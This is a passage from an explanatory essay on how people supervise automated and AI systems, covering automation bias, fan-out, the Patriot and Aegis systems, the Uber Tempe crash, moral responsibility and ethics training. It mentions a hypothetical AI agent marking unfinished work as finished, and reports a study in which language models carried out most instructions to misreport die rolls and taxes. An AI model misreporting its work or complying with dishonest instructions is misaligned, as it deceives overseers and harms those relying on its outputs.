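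The interval is wide, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two parts of the cue. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so anything that made doctors more suspicious would tend to raise their scores. At a realistic error rate, the same suspicion might lower them. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, and other LLMs can probably spot planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes, which they may be prone to make too. Qazi and colleagues had registered a planned enrolment of 50, and exceeding it is harmless only if they chose the larger number without looking at the results.

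A similar cue did not make students more accurate or faster in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. The 131 students each planned 200 missions by choosing the better of two uncrewed vehicles, with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half of them were also told whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

They did use the label, rejecting more of the aid's advice, both wrong and correct, when it was only somewhat confident. In signal detection terms, the label shifted their threshold for accepting advice from one mission to the next but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. The paper also reviews a 2006 experiment in which seeing an aid's confidence made pilots less prone to automation bias when dealing with ice. Even there, a common strategy was to disagree with the aid whenever its confidence was low, so pilots rejected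 some correct advice.

The results may differ because the information came from different sources. The students saw the aid's confidence score for its own answers, while the doctors saw a cue from three other models, which was closer to a second opinion. If that explains the difference, a hospital would do better to buy a system that provides a second opinion from other models than one that shows its own confidence score.

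The students did work faster and more accurately, and reported a lower workload, when they could see how the aid had reached its advice, such as which weather conditions it had taken into account and its predictions of how they would affect each vehicle. But some earlier experiments found that such explanations also made people more likely to agree with the aid, and in one, people became worse at telling good advice from bad.

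Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the components of such a display separately. At Google DeepMind, they asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's LLM, Gemini, were accurate. Some had help from an AI fact-checker, which came in ten versions. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. On these, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, and people working without it were right 71.3% of the time.

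People relied too much on the fact-checker when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing only search results and quotations from sources helped them when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But as people gained practice, this evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. An employer who chooses a display by testing it on beginners should therefore test it again a few months later.

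Jain and colleagues also used the AI's confidence to decide who should judge each sentence. The AI's verdict stood when the AI was confident, and people judged the rest. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also had the evidence. The drawback is that nobody checks the AI's confident verdicts. By the researchers' figures, these included about 125 of the roughly 236 errors the AI made in 1,918 sentences.

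The method also fails if an AI is about as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. This was the main difficulty in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), where the method gained only 0.4 points on a mixture of tasks that included spotting deception. On the questions where the AI was least confident, the study also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%, but mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so this display would be little help to a supervisor whose job is to catch errors.

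### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A workstation can also hide the AI's answer until the supervisor has recorded her own. For a radiologist, this would work as follows:

1. She reads the scan with the software's marks hidden.
2. She records what she found and how sure she is, and can no longer change the entry.
3. The workstation shows her the software's output.
4. If the two disagree, she looks at the disputed region again and records a final decision with a reason.

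A radiologist who has to search the scan and record a decision before seeing the software's output saves less effort by relying on it. Jain and colleagues cite research in which requiring a first decision reduced over-reliance. Deciding first should help particularly with omission errors, because she searches the whole scan without knowing which parts the software left unflagged. It also keeps her in practice, and the records show how often the software changed her decision for the better and for the worse.

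Entering her own reading first doesn't stop a radiologist from changing it for the worse once she sees the software's answer, as some medical students did in the pilot described earlier. It also takes time, and a radiologist in a hurry may enter "normal" just to make the answer appear. A hospital could reduce the extra time by initially hiding the output for only a random tenth of the scans. An AI agent's supervisor has no work to judge until the agent produces it, so she can instead write down what a correct result should contain before she opens the agent's report.

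### Long watches and lost sleep

Bainbridge noted that people lose vigilance after about half an hour at a quiet display, however motivated they are, so a lecture on staying alert is unlikely to help much. An organisation can work around this limit by scheduling two operators to swap between monitoring and more active work every half hour. A radiologist who is alone at night has nobody to swap with, which is a reason to add a second person rather than lengthen the training.

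Another experiment on the space-capsule simulation tested the effect of lack of sleep. In it, 32 engineering students worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. They had an aid for two hours of each session. For half the students, it only diagnosed faults, and for the others it also handled them once the student agreed.

The aid made its first mistake, a wrong diagnosis, towards the end of the second session. Seven of the 16 students who encountered it during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who encountered it at night. By an exact test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 27.

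The tired students checked more carefully. At night, they opened 97% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% during the day, and took about three seconds longer. They may have known that they were likely to make mistakes and tried harder to avoid them. The extra effort came with slower reactions on a secondary task and a higher reported workload. When the aid stopped working, students who were used to having it handle faults had more trouble handling them alone at night than during the day.

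The experiment doesn't justify keeping supervisors up all night, because the students had lost only one night's sleep and faced a new fault about every seven minutes, which gave them little chance to drift off. A supervisor on her fourth night shift in a row, with a system that hardly ever fails, has much less to keep her alert. The experiment does show that careful checking is poor evidence that someone is rested enough to take over by hand, so employers should make sure that anyone who may have to take over has slept.

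### How many systems can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can manage *fan-out*. A common estimate is:

N = 1 + (time a system can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes)

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use neglect time, the time a robot can be left alone, as a measure of its autonomy. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, neglect time lasts until the robot's performance drops below a set threshold, and an intervention lasts until the operator has raised it again.

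Suppose a system can run alone for 120 seconds and each intervention takes 30 seconds. While one system runs, the supervisor can attend to four others before it needs her again, so she can manage five. If checking each system properly raises the intervention time to 60 seconds, she has time for only two others and can manage three. An employer who teaches supervisors to verify more thoroughly may therefore have to give them fewer systems so that they have time to use what they have learned.

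The formula can also be used to calculate how long each vehicle must run without help. Waymo had about one remote agent on duty for every 43 vehicles. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, a car would have to go at least 21 minutes between requests for the agents to keep up.

Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes that systems need help in perfect rotation and that the supervisor never pauses. If both times instead varied randomly around 120 and 30 seconds, as in a standard queueing model, a system that needed help would wait about 37 seconds on average with five systems and about 14 seconds with three. It would perform below standard while it waited.

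Whether such a wait matters depends on the job. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* shows that variation in the two times, and the rule for choosing which robot to help first, can change the maximum size of a team. The maximum was never below the formula's estimate, partly because an extra robot can get more work done without taking up more of the person's time. Adding a robot makes sense when the robots are surveying an area and waiting wastes only time, but a driverless car waiting on a level crossing could be hit by a train.

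The formula leaves out several other things:

- the time the supervisor needs to remember what a system was doing when she returns to it;
- the time she spends looking for problems that no system has reported;
- breaks, and the decline of attention over a shift;
- requests that arrive together, as they might in a power failure;
- the harm that a delay or a hasty decision could cause.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, propose a model for estimating how many robots one operator can supervise, which they found more accurate than the usual models based on neglect time. In practice, staffing has ranged from two or three operators per robot to one operator for 16 robots. An employer should treat the calculated number as a rough ceiling and try a smaller one first.

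For AI agents, the time an agent can work alone and the time its supervisor needs to check its work tend to grow together. An agent that can work alone for 20 minutes and needs a 10-minute check gives a fan-out of three. A better agent might work alone for two hours, but if its supervisor then needs an hour to check its work, she can still manage only three.

### The same kind of machine in two organisations

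An organisation can affect how much its people defer to a machine without changing the machine. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis, two systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down. Both have settings that range from identifying every target by hand to firing automatically unless a person intervenes.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
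|---|---|---|
| Training | Critics said it emphasised rote drills over judgement | A 1991 manual warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may malfunction |
| Doctrine | Operators came to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | People's decisions come first, and several qualified sailors help to identify each target |
| Default setting | Automatic engagement, according to guidance from 2002 | Human decision preferred; crews can identify targets by hand even in an automatic mode |
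| Notable failure | Two allied aircraft shot down in 2003, with three deaths | An Iranian airliner shot down in 1988, with nearly 300 deaths |

The Army chose its default because a crew has very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. But in some of the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target. Giving people the final decision did not prevent these errors, because drills and past success had taught them to agree with the machine. The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures. It criticised the displays, software and protocols, as well as the way the Army operated the system.

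The Navy made the opposite mistake in 1988. Aegis correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew of the USS Vincennes, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down. An organisation that only encourages its people to doubt the machine may therefore replace one kind of error with the other.

The comparison can't show that the Army's training caused its accidents, because the two services also differed in doctrine, crew size and default setting, and faced different threats. The Navy's manual appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. Comparing error rates would also require knowing how often each system's crews made the right decision.

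### The trained operator in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the employee's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip.

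The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The car detected the woman in its path 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

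More training might not have helped, because Uber's course was already substantial. It lasted at least three weeks and included a written test and a driving test. On a closed track, trainees practised with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, including people crossing where they shouldn't. Uber also banned phone use. The investigators concluded that neither the employee's experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor in the crash.

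They found a good deal wrong with the car and the company:

- The software did not expect people to cross the road away from a crosswalk.
- When it detected an emergency that required hard braking, it waited one second before acting, partly to give the operator a chance to take over. It would not then brake hard merely to soften a crash that it couldn't prevent.
- Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with the test equipment.
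- About five months before the crash, Uber had started to send out one employee per car instead of two, after a tablet made it easier to record events during a drive.
- Managers rarely watched the video from the cameras that faced the operators. Even so, in less than a year they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. They retrained nine and dismissed nine.

Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of driving, nine times Bainbridge's half-hour limit. The comparison isn't exact, because a road offers more to look at than a quiet control panel, but four and a half hours is still a long time to watch a car drive itself. A better display can also make supervision worse. The tablet reduced the work of recording events, but Uber then left one person to do both that work and the supervision.

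After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car and monitored operators' attention as they drove. It left the Volvo's emergency braking on and limited its tests to 25 mph. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problems. (It does not assign blame, which is a separate question from how to prevent the next crash.)

The Tempe crash shows that a person can complete a long course, know the rules and still fail to monitor, but it does not show that the course was useless. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and a single crash is no measure of how often a trained operator had prevented an accident on it. It seems likely that a second employee would have prevented this crash, but that is not certain.

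The evidence about the brakes is stronger because engineers could test them. British researchers recreated the crash on a closed course, using a standard car of the same model with working emergency braking. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

### Is it a training problem or a design problem?

Safety specialists often ask whether another person with the same training would have made the same mistake in the same situation. If a competent colleague probably would have, replacing or retraining the individual is unlikely to help. For a supervisor of an AI system, that idea leads to five questions:

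1. Was the information she needed available, in a form she could use?
2. Did she have time to check it, given her other duties?
3. Could she act on what she found, and was she allowed to?
4. Can she do the task in a quiet test, with enough time and a warning that there may be errors?
5. Do competent supervisors keep doing it during real shifts, when errors are rare?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the employer should change the conditions first. A no to the fourth suggests that the supervisor needs training, because she lacks the skill even in favourable conditions. Supervisors who pass the quiet test but fail at work have the skill, and the cause is probably the schedule, the workload, the incentives or the automation.

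| Problem | What is missing | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A remote agent gets a blurred picture of a school bus | Information | A better camera, and a rule that the car waits when the picture is unclear |
| A radiologist gets 75 minutes of scans an hour | Time | More readers |
| A supervisor must phone a manager before stopping a system | Authority | Permission to stop it herself |
| A trainee can't explain what the software's probability score means | Skill | Training |
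| The test-vehicle operator in Tempe watches her phone | Attention throughout a shift | Automatic braking, a second operator and attention monitoring |
| A Patriot crew confirms the wrong target | Time, and practice in judging | A slower default where the threat allows it, and drills with ambiguous targets |

The fifth question is the hardest to answer because an employer has to know how competent people behave when nobody is testing them. In the Tempe case, 18 operators were caught with their phones even though managers seldom checked, which suggests that the problem went beyond one careless employee. Planting errors during ordinary shifts would give a better answer in jobs where that is safe.

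Sometimes it will still be unclear whether training or a change to the work would help more. Radiologists who keep missing bleeds that the software has also missed may need more practice or just more time. A hospital could randomly assign them to a course, two extra minutes per scan, both or neither, then compare how many of the software's errors each group catches and how many of its correct findings each group rejects.

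## How does automation change moral judgement and responsibility?

Automation can lead people to change life-or-death decisions when a machine contradicts them and they are unsure of the facts. It can also make dishonesty easier, because people can ask a machine for a result without saying how to get it. There is less evidence that merely working through a screen dulls a supervisor's conscience. Nearly all the experiments used simulated harm or very small sums of money, and few tested professionals.

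### Five ethical decisions

A supervisor may have to override an output that is accurate on average but unfair to one person. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, gives the example of APACHE, a scoring system hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. It predicts well for groups of patients, but not for individuals. A doctor who knows something important that the score leaves out may have to overrule it. She needs such a reason, because if she overrules the score out of pity, she will treat patients with the same prospects differently.

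The radiologist may have to stop a system even though doing so could harm others. Suppose the CT software starts missing obvious bleeds but also moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. If she switches it off, a patient whose bleed it would have flagged may wait longer, but if she leaves it on, her colleagues may trust a scan that it wrongly passed.

A supervisor may have to act without knowing who will be harmed. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was about to attack, and a mistake either way could have killed people. According to Cummings, their display didn't show how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending, so they had to compare successive readings and work it out themselves during a battle. A better display would have made the facts clearer, but the crew would still have had to decide how sure they needed to be before firing.

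*Reporting a fault against the employer's interest* is different because the supervisor may already know what she ought to do. Suppose she finds that an AI agent has been marking unfinished work as finished, a week before her employer is due to deliver it. Reporting this could lose the company a contract, while staying silent does her no harm until something breaks.

Finally, the supervisor may have to *refuse to approve what she has had no time to check*. Cummings reports that Patriot crews in Iraq had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Doing nothing counted as approval, so an operator who was still unsure after nine seconds had to act to prevent the shot. A radiologist with more scans than she can read has a milder version of the problem, since she can leave reports unsigned, but then the queue grows.

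### Does distance make harm easier?

Cummings argues that a computer interface can act as a *moral buffer*, giving people psychological distance from their actions and making them feel less accountable. She did not test this herself. She relies partly on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which people believed they were giving electric shocks to someone who was really an actor. By her account, 35% refused to continue when the victim was in another place and out of contact, compared with 70% when the victim was in view.

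Milgram's visible victims were also close by, so this comparison can't show whether nearness or visibility mattered more. Drone crews are a useful test because they are far from their targets but can see them well. In *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones*, Enemark (2023) argues that a drone's cameras can reveal a distant person's humanity and make the operator less willing to kill. He also warns of *moral injury*, the lasting distress of having done something one believes was wrong. He recommends letting operators refuse a strike they reasonably believe is immoral, partly because commanders and colleagues may be watching the same video and expecting them to go ahead.

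Enemark's essay is also an argument, with no measurements of drone crews. Even if many operators suffer afterwards, that would not show that they decide more carefully beforehand. But his point counts against the simplest version of the moral buffer, in which every extra mile makes killing easier. How much of the victim the operator sees may matter more than distance. If so, the buffer could be stronger in an office than in a drone squadron, because a benefits officer sees only a form and the supervisor of an AI agent may see only a log.

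### Taking a robot's advice on whether to kill

The best-known experiments on AI advice about killing are in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They tested 135 people in a university laboratory and 423 online. Each of the 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission went as follows:

1. Eight pictures flashed up for about two thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians.
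2. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had been.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, though the participant didn't know this.
4. The participant could change the answer, then chose whether to fire a missile.

The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible. Still, when the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. They reversed their decision about whether to fire roughly as often. In the first experiment, 72% of initial identifications were right, but only 54% were right after the robot disagreed. Since the robot disagreed in half of the rounds, its advice lowered participants' overall accuracy by roughly nine percentage points.

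A humanlike appearance explains little of this. People changed their identification 65% of the time even when the adviser was a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

The result is alarming, but it reflects participants' uncertainty more than their conscience. They had to remember a glimpse, and their average confidence in their first answer was only about 55 out of 100. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to an apparently better judge is reasonable, and they got no feedback that could have revealed that the robot was guessing. Nobody received the same advice from a person, so the experiments can't show that a machine's advice overrides moral judgement more than a person's would. Participants also kept some reluctance to kill, since they were less likely to abandon an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy".

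Trainee officers behaved differently in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues. In August and September 2024, 54 Australian cadets and then another 27 played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger, who might pull out a rifle or a camera. The screen showed a correct AI label, a wrong one or no label.

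The labels made no significant difference to the cadets' decisions, even after the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for the second group. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a mistake. Perhaps they resisted bad advice because they could check the clips themselves, whereas Holbrook and colleagues' participants had to rely on memory. Military training may also have helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

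The second group was also small. It made only about 100 decisions with each kind of label, so by a rough calculation the researchers could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points. The cadets thought the labels mattered more than the statistics suggest. With blurred clips and wrong labels, they reported a harmful effect on their decision 45% of the time.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also warn of *moral deskilling*, in which people who leave ethical decisions to AI gradually lose the ability to make them. This is plausible, since other skills fade without practice, but a single 20-minute session is too short to test it.

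### Letting a machine do the cheating

A second proposed mechanism is shared responsibility. A person who produces a result together with a machine may feel less responsible for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied a form of this in people who delegate tasks to AI. Their 597 participants saw ten private die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it.

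| How the participant produced the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study with 801 people, the results were very similar among those who chose to delegate. Using a machine reduced honesty even when people had to spell out the false reports. Honesty fell much further when they could give vague instructions, such as setting a dial to profit, which didn't require telling the machine to lie.

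Being able to give vague instructions may matter more than whether the instructions go to a machine. In a later study, participants wrote ordinary instructions to a person and to a large language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. But in a tax game, participants intended to declare slightly less of their income through a machine (82.9%) than through a person (85.0%).

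Human and AI recipients differed far more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so current systems may behave differently. The best remedy Köbis and colleagues found was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to each user's instructions, which is hard to do for every task an agent might perform.

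An employer who replaces staff with AI agents may therefore lose people who would have refused a dishonest order. The agents' supervisor could be the only person left able to refuse. The experiments can't show how often this would matter at work, because the participants played for very small sums and gave instructions instead of monitoring a system they were accountable for.

### Who feels responsible for the crash?

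People may also feel less responsible because they have a weaker *sense of agency*, the feeling that one's own action caused a result. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 non-experts to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, the screen listed six actions, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. The right action was available in the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

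Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with a choice. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation. Having an AI narrow the options from six actions to two made no significant difference, though the study may have been too small to detect a gradual decline in people's sense of responsibility.

Unfortunately, the single-option condition was also the only one in which the AI's help improved decisions. Participants with two, four or six options performed about equally well, and those with one did better. A designer who cares only about preventing crashes would therefore remove the choice, which would also remove much of the reason for having a human supervisor.

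Participants who felt less responsible did not simply pass the responsibility to someone else. They held the developer about as responsible in every condition. Faas and colleagues report the same for the AI in their abstract, although their results include a difference between the groups with one option and six. If people treated responsibility as a fixed amount to divide up, the developer or the AI should have received clearly more when the participant took less.

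The participants with one option were largely right that they lacked control. Those with more options felt more responsible for the final crash, which is stranger, because they couldn't have prevented it either. An interface that offers useless choices could make a conscientious supervisor feel guilty for an accident she couldn't control. However, the participants with more options had made more mistakes in the earlier emergencies, and may have been thinking of those when they gave their ratings.

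### Blame for the nearest person

The fourth mechanism concerns how other people assign blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

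Elish developed the idea by analysing well-known accidents and their media coverage. Such cases can show that misplaced blame happens, but not how common it is or whether automation makes it more common. Automation could also make supervisors feel less responsible while the public blames them more than they deserve.

*This morning's Observer column* applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Air France pilots, and the Uber employee in Tempe. The Uber case fits only partly. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it, but Uber's decisions about staffing, braking and monitoring had left little else to prevent it. She can't be excused completely, because she could have looked up, but blaming only her would shield Uber's decisions from criticism.

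### When is it fair to hold a supervisor responsible?

The main argument for holding supervisors responsible is that somebody has to answer for what a system does. Enemark argues that AI probably can't bear moral responsibility, so if no person controls the important functions of a weapon, it could cause an injustice for which nobody can fairly answer. Accountability may also make supervisors more careful. Cummings describes a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which participants using a flight simulator made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to justify their strategies and results. Accountability did not significantly help the professional pilots described earlier, so this benefit is uncertain.

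The main argument against holding supervisors responsible is that they may have formal authority but no real control. Faas and colleagues argue that a choice between useless options is a "pseudo-choice", which should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight. If it did, an employer could hire someone mainly to take the blame.

Responsibility can also lie with people above the operator. In *An Ethics Framework for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lee describes the RAF's Reaper drone as part of a larger political and military system, whose command hierarchy is operationally and ethically accountable for how it fights. He points out that neither traditional just war ethics nor humanitarian law requires continuous human control of weapons. On this view, a commander can be responsible for an attack that no operator individually approved, and a hospital's managers can be responsible for a missed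 bleed if they left too little time to look for it.

These positions are easier to reconcile if one asks what the supervisor could actually have done. Philosophers usually require that a responsible person knew enough about the situation and helped to cause the outcome. In practice, a supervisor therefore needs knowledge, time, authority and real control to be responsible. Enemark's account of human control includes similar requirements, such as being able to intervene in time, but adds that the person must not trust the AI too much.

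| Supervisor | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Real control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot operator in 2003 | Poor: confusing displays and too little training | Ten seconds | Could veto | Only if the veto came in time |
| Uber operator in Tempe | Available if she had watched the road | Two to four seconds | Could take over | Steering and brakes |
| Drone overseer in the final emergency | Could see the problem, but not that every action would fail | Seven seconds | Could choose or reject | None |
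| Radiologist with 75 minutes of scans an hour | Trained to find bleeds | Too little for every scan | Could overrule the software | Only over scans she has time to read |

By these conditions, the Uber operator bears more responsibility than the other three, though she shares it with her employer. The drone overseer bears none for the final crash, however guilty she feels. The Patriot operator is harder to judge, because ten seconds might be enough time to catch an obvious mistake but not an ambiguous one.

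The radiologist's case shows that lack of time can change what she is responsible for. It would be unfair to blame her for missing a small bleed in a scan she had 20 seconds to read. But if she signs the report as though she had read the scan properly, she is responsible for that, because she could have refused to sign or told the hospital she had not checked the scan. Her managers are responsible for a workload that makes such refusals necessary. If they would dismiss her for refusing, they also bear more of the blame for the signature, although the patient's doctor would still be relying on her word.

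## Does ethics training improve supervisors' decisions?

Ethics training may improve how people behave, even in war, but there is hardly any evidence on whether it improves the decisions of people who supervise automation. One reason is that ethical decisions are hard to grade. If a radiologist switches off software that missed obvious bleeds but also moved urgent patients up the queue, sensible colleagues might disagree about whether she was right, and no later scan can settle the question as it could if she had missed a bleed herself.

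### What can a test of ethics measure?

Because people disagree about the right answer, researchers measure things that are easier to agree on.

| Score | Example for a drone supervisor | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She lists the conditions for opening fire | She knows the rules | She may not follow them |
| Quality of reasoning | She explains a hard choice to two assessors | She sees who is affected and can defend her choice | People can argue well and act badly |
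| Agreement with agreed rules | She refuses a strike that the rules forbid and approves one they allow | Her judgement in clear cases | It says little about hard cases, and the rules may be wrong |
| Conduct | Her records from real shifts | What she does when it counts | Serious cases are rare, and people may hide what they did |

Knowledge is the weakest of the four, because someone can pass a written test on a rule and still break it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a British marine who shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner in 2011 and then told his teammates that he had just broken the Geneva Convention.

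Scores for reasoning depend on who awards them, so two assessors should mark each answer without knowing who took the course. Their raw agreement can mislead because some of it happens by chance. If each assessor passes 80% of answers, they would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 85%, they achieve only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance: (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.53. Marking this inconsistent could easily hide a small difference between trained and untrained people.

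Supervisors' agreement with rules is easier to score, and the method for separating hits from false alarms works for it too. A hit is refusing an action the rules forbid, and a false alarm is refusing one they require.

A supervisor may also make a wrong decision because they misread what they saw. In the Australian shooting experiment, for clear clips with wrong AI labels, the researchers' model gave a 94% chance of a correct decision when a stranger in military clothing pulled out a rifle, but 32% when he pulled out an oddly shaped camera. The cadets were usually confident even when they were wrong. Many of them presumably took the camera for a weapon, and a lecture on sparing civilians wouldn't have helped them recognise it. Testers should therefore ask people what they thought they saw before judging what they did.

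### What have courses in science and business achieved?

The results from other fields are mixed. *A meta analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* pooled 25 programmes and found that they had minimal impact on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. *How Do We Know What Works?*, by Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues, reports that later meta-analyses found a positive effect on average, but that the effect varied considerably between programmes.

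Averaging different outcomes can also be misleading. Suppose a course improves knowledge by 0.8 standard deviations but has no effect on conduct. The average effect is 0.4, which looks reasonably good even though conduct has not improved. *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, which analysed 75 effect sizes from 30 studies, concluded that researchers should examine different learning outcomes separately.

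In business ethics, focused workshops for working professionals have done especially well. In the sciences, courses that combine online and classroom teaching have done best. Online teaching suits rules, but people learn to reason through a problem better face to face. However, the courses compared also differed in other ways. For example, the organisers of a short workshop may have tested exactly what they had just taught.

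The courses are hard to compare because, as *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* points out, they have different aims and their organisers evaluate them differently. Medicine has the same shortage of good evidence. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) looked for quantitative studies with either a before-and-after test or an untaught comparison group. It found 26, the earliest from 1990, though medical schools everywhere regard ethics as a basic part of the curriculum.

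Training can also backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports that its intervention did not work as intended and seemed to encourage people to rationalise. The paper also cites research in which ethics training left people overconfident about their ability to handle problems. This is a difficulty for trainers, who often aim to build confidence. *Battlefield ethics training* lists it among the objectives for military courses, along with noticing and judging moral problems. Confidence is useful to a supervisor who has to contradict her boss, but the Australian cadets showed that people can be confident and still make the wrong decision.

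### Can an hour of discussion change how soldiers behave?

The most relevant study of conduct comes from the Iraq War. Surveys in 2006 and 2007 had found that fewer than half of US soldiers would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian, and that about 6% had hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily. Many of these soldiers had already received ethics training. *Compromised Conscience*, a review of moral injury in the emergency services, attributes the failure of much military ethics training to its theoretical and legalistic content, and notes that most soldiers in Iraq were dissatisfied with slide presentations.

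A US general therefore ordered a new course. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) evaluated it in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The course took 60 to 90 minutes. Soldiers who had fought together met in small groups, watched short clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, and discussed them with their own leader. In one clip, soldiers had to work out whether a child was a combatant. Senior leaders taught the leaders below them, who then taught the next level down using the same script.

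The researchers compared anonymous surveys of 397 soldiers before the training and 421 soldiers three to four months after it.

| Soldiers who said that they… | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| had met ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| had insulted or cursed civilians in their presence | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
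| had hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| thought torture should be allowed to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

These are large changes for such a short course. By a standard calculation, the fall in property damage was probably between 5 and 13 percentage points. The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a drop of nearly 6 points to no change. There was also no clear change in how many soldiers said their unit bent or ignored the rules of engagement, which state when soldiers may use force. Even after the training, four in ten did not say they would report a comrade.

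The whole brigade took the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The surveys were anonymous and drew separate samples, so the researchers couldn't follow individual soldiers. They also relied on self-reports, and between the two surveys every soldier's own leader had told him which answers the Army wanted. Anonymity and the delay reduce the risk that soldiers repeated those answers, but they don't remove it, especially for questions about what a soldier *would* do.

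Warner and colleagues argue that time can't explain the improvement, because soldiers' conduct in Iraq generally got worse the longer they stayed. They also note that the second sample had seen more combat. But the combat questions covered the whole deployment, while the second survey's misconduct questions covered only the previous three months. The share of soldiers who had ever been attacked or ambushed was 50% in the first survey and 51% in the second, about seven months later. Few soldiers can have been attacked for the first time in between, which suggests that those months were quieter. Since combat exposure was the strongest predictor of misconduct, a lull could explain some of the improvement.

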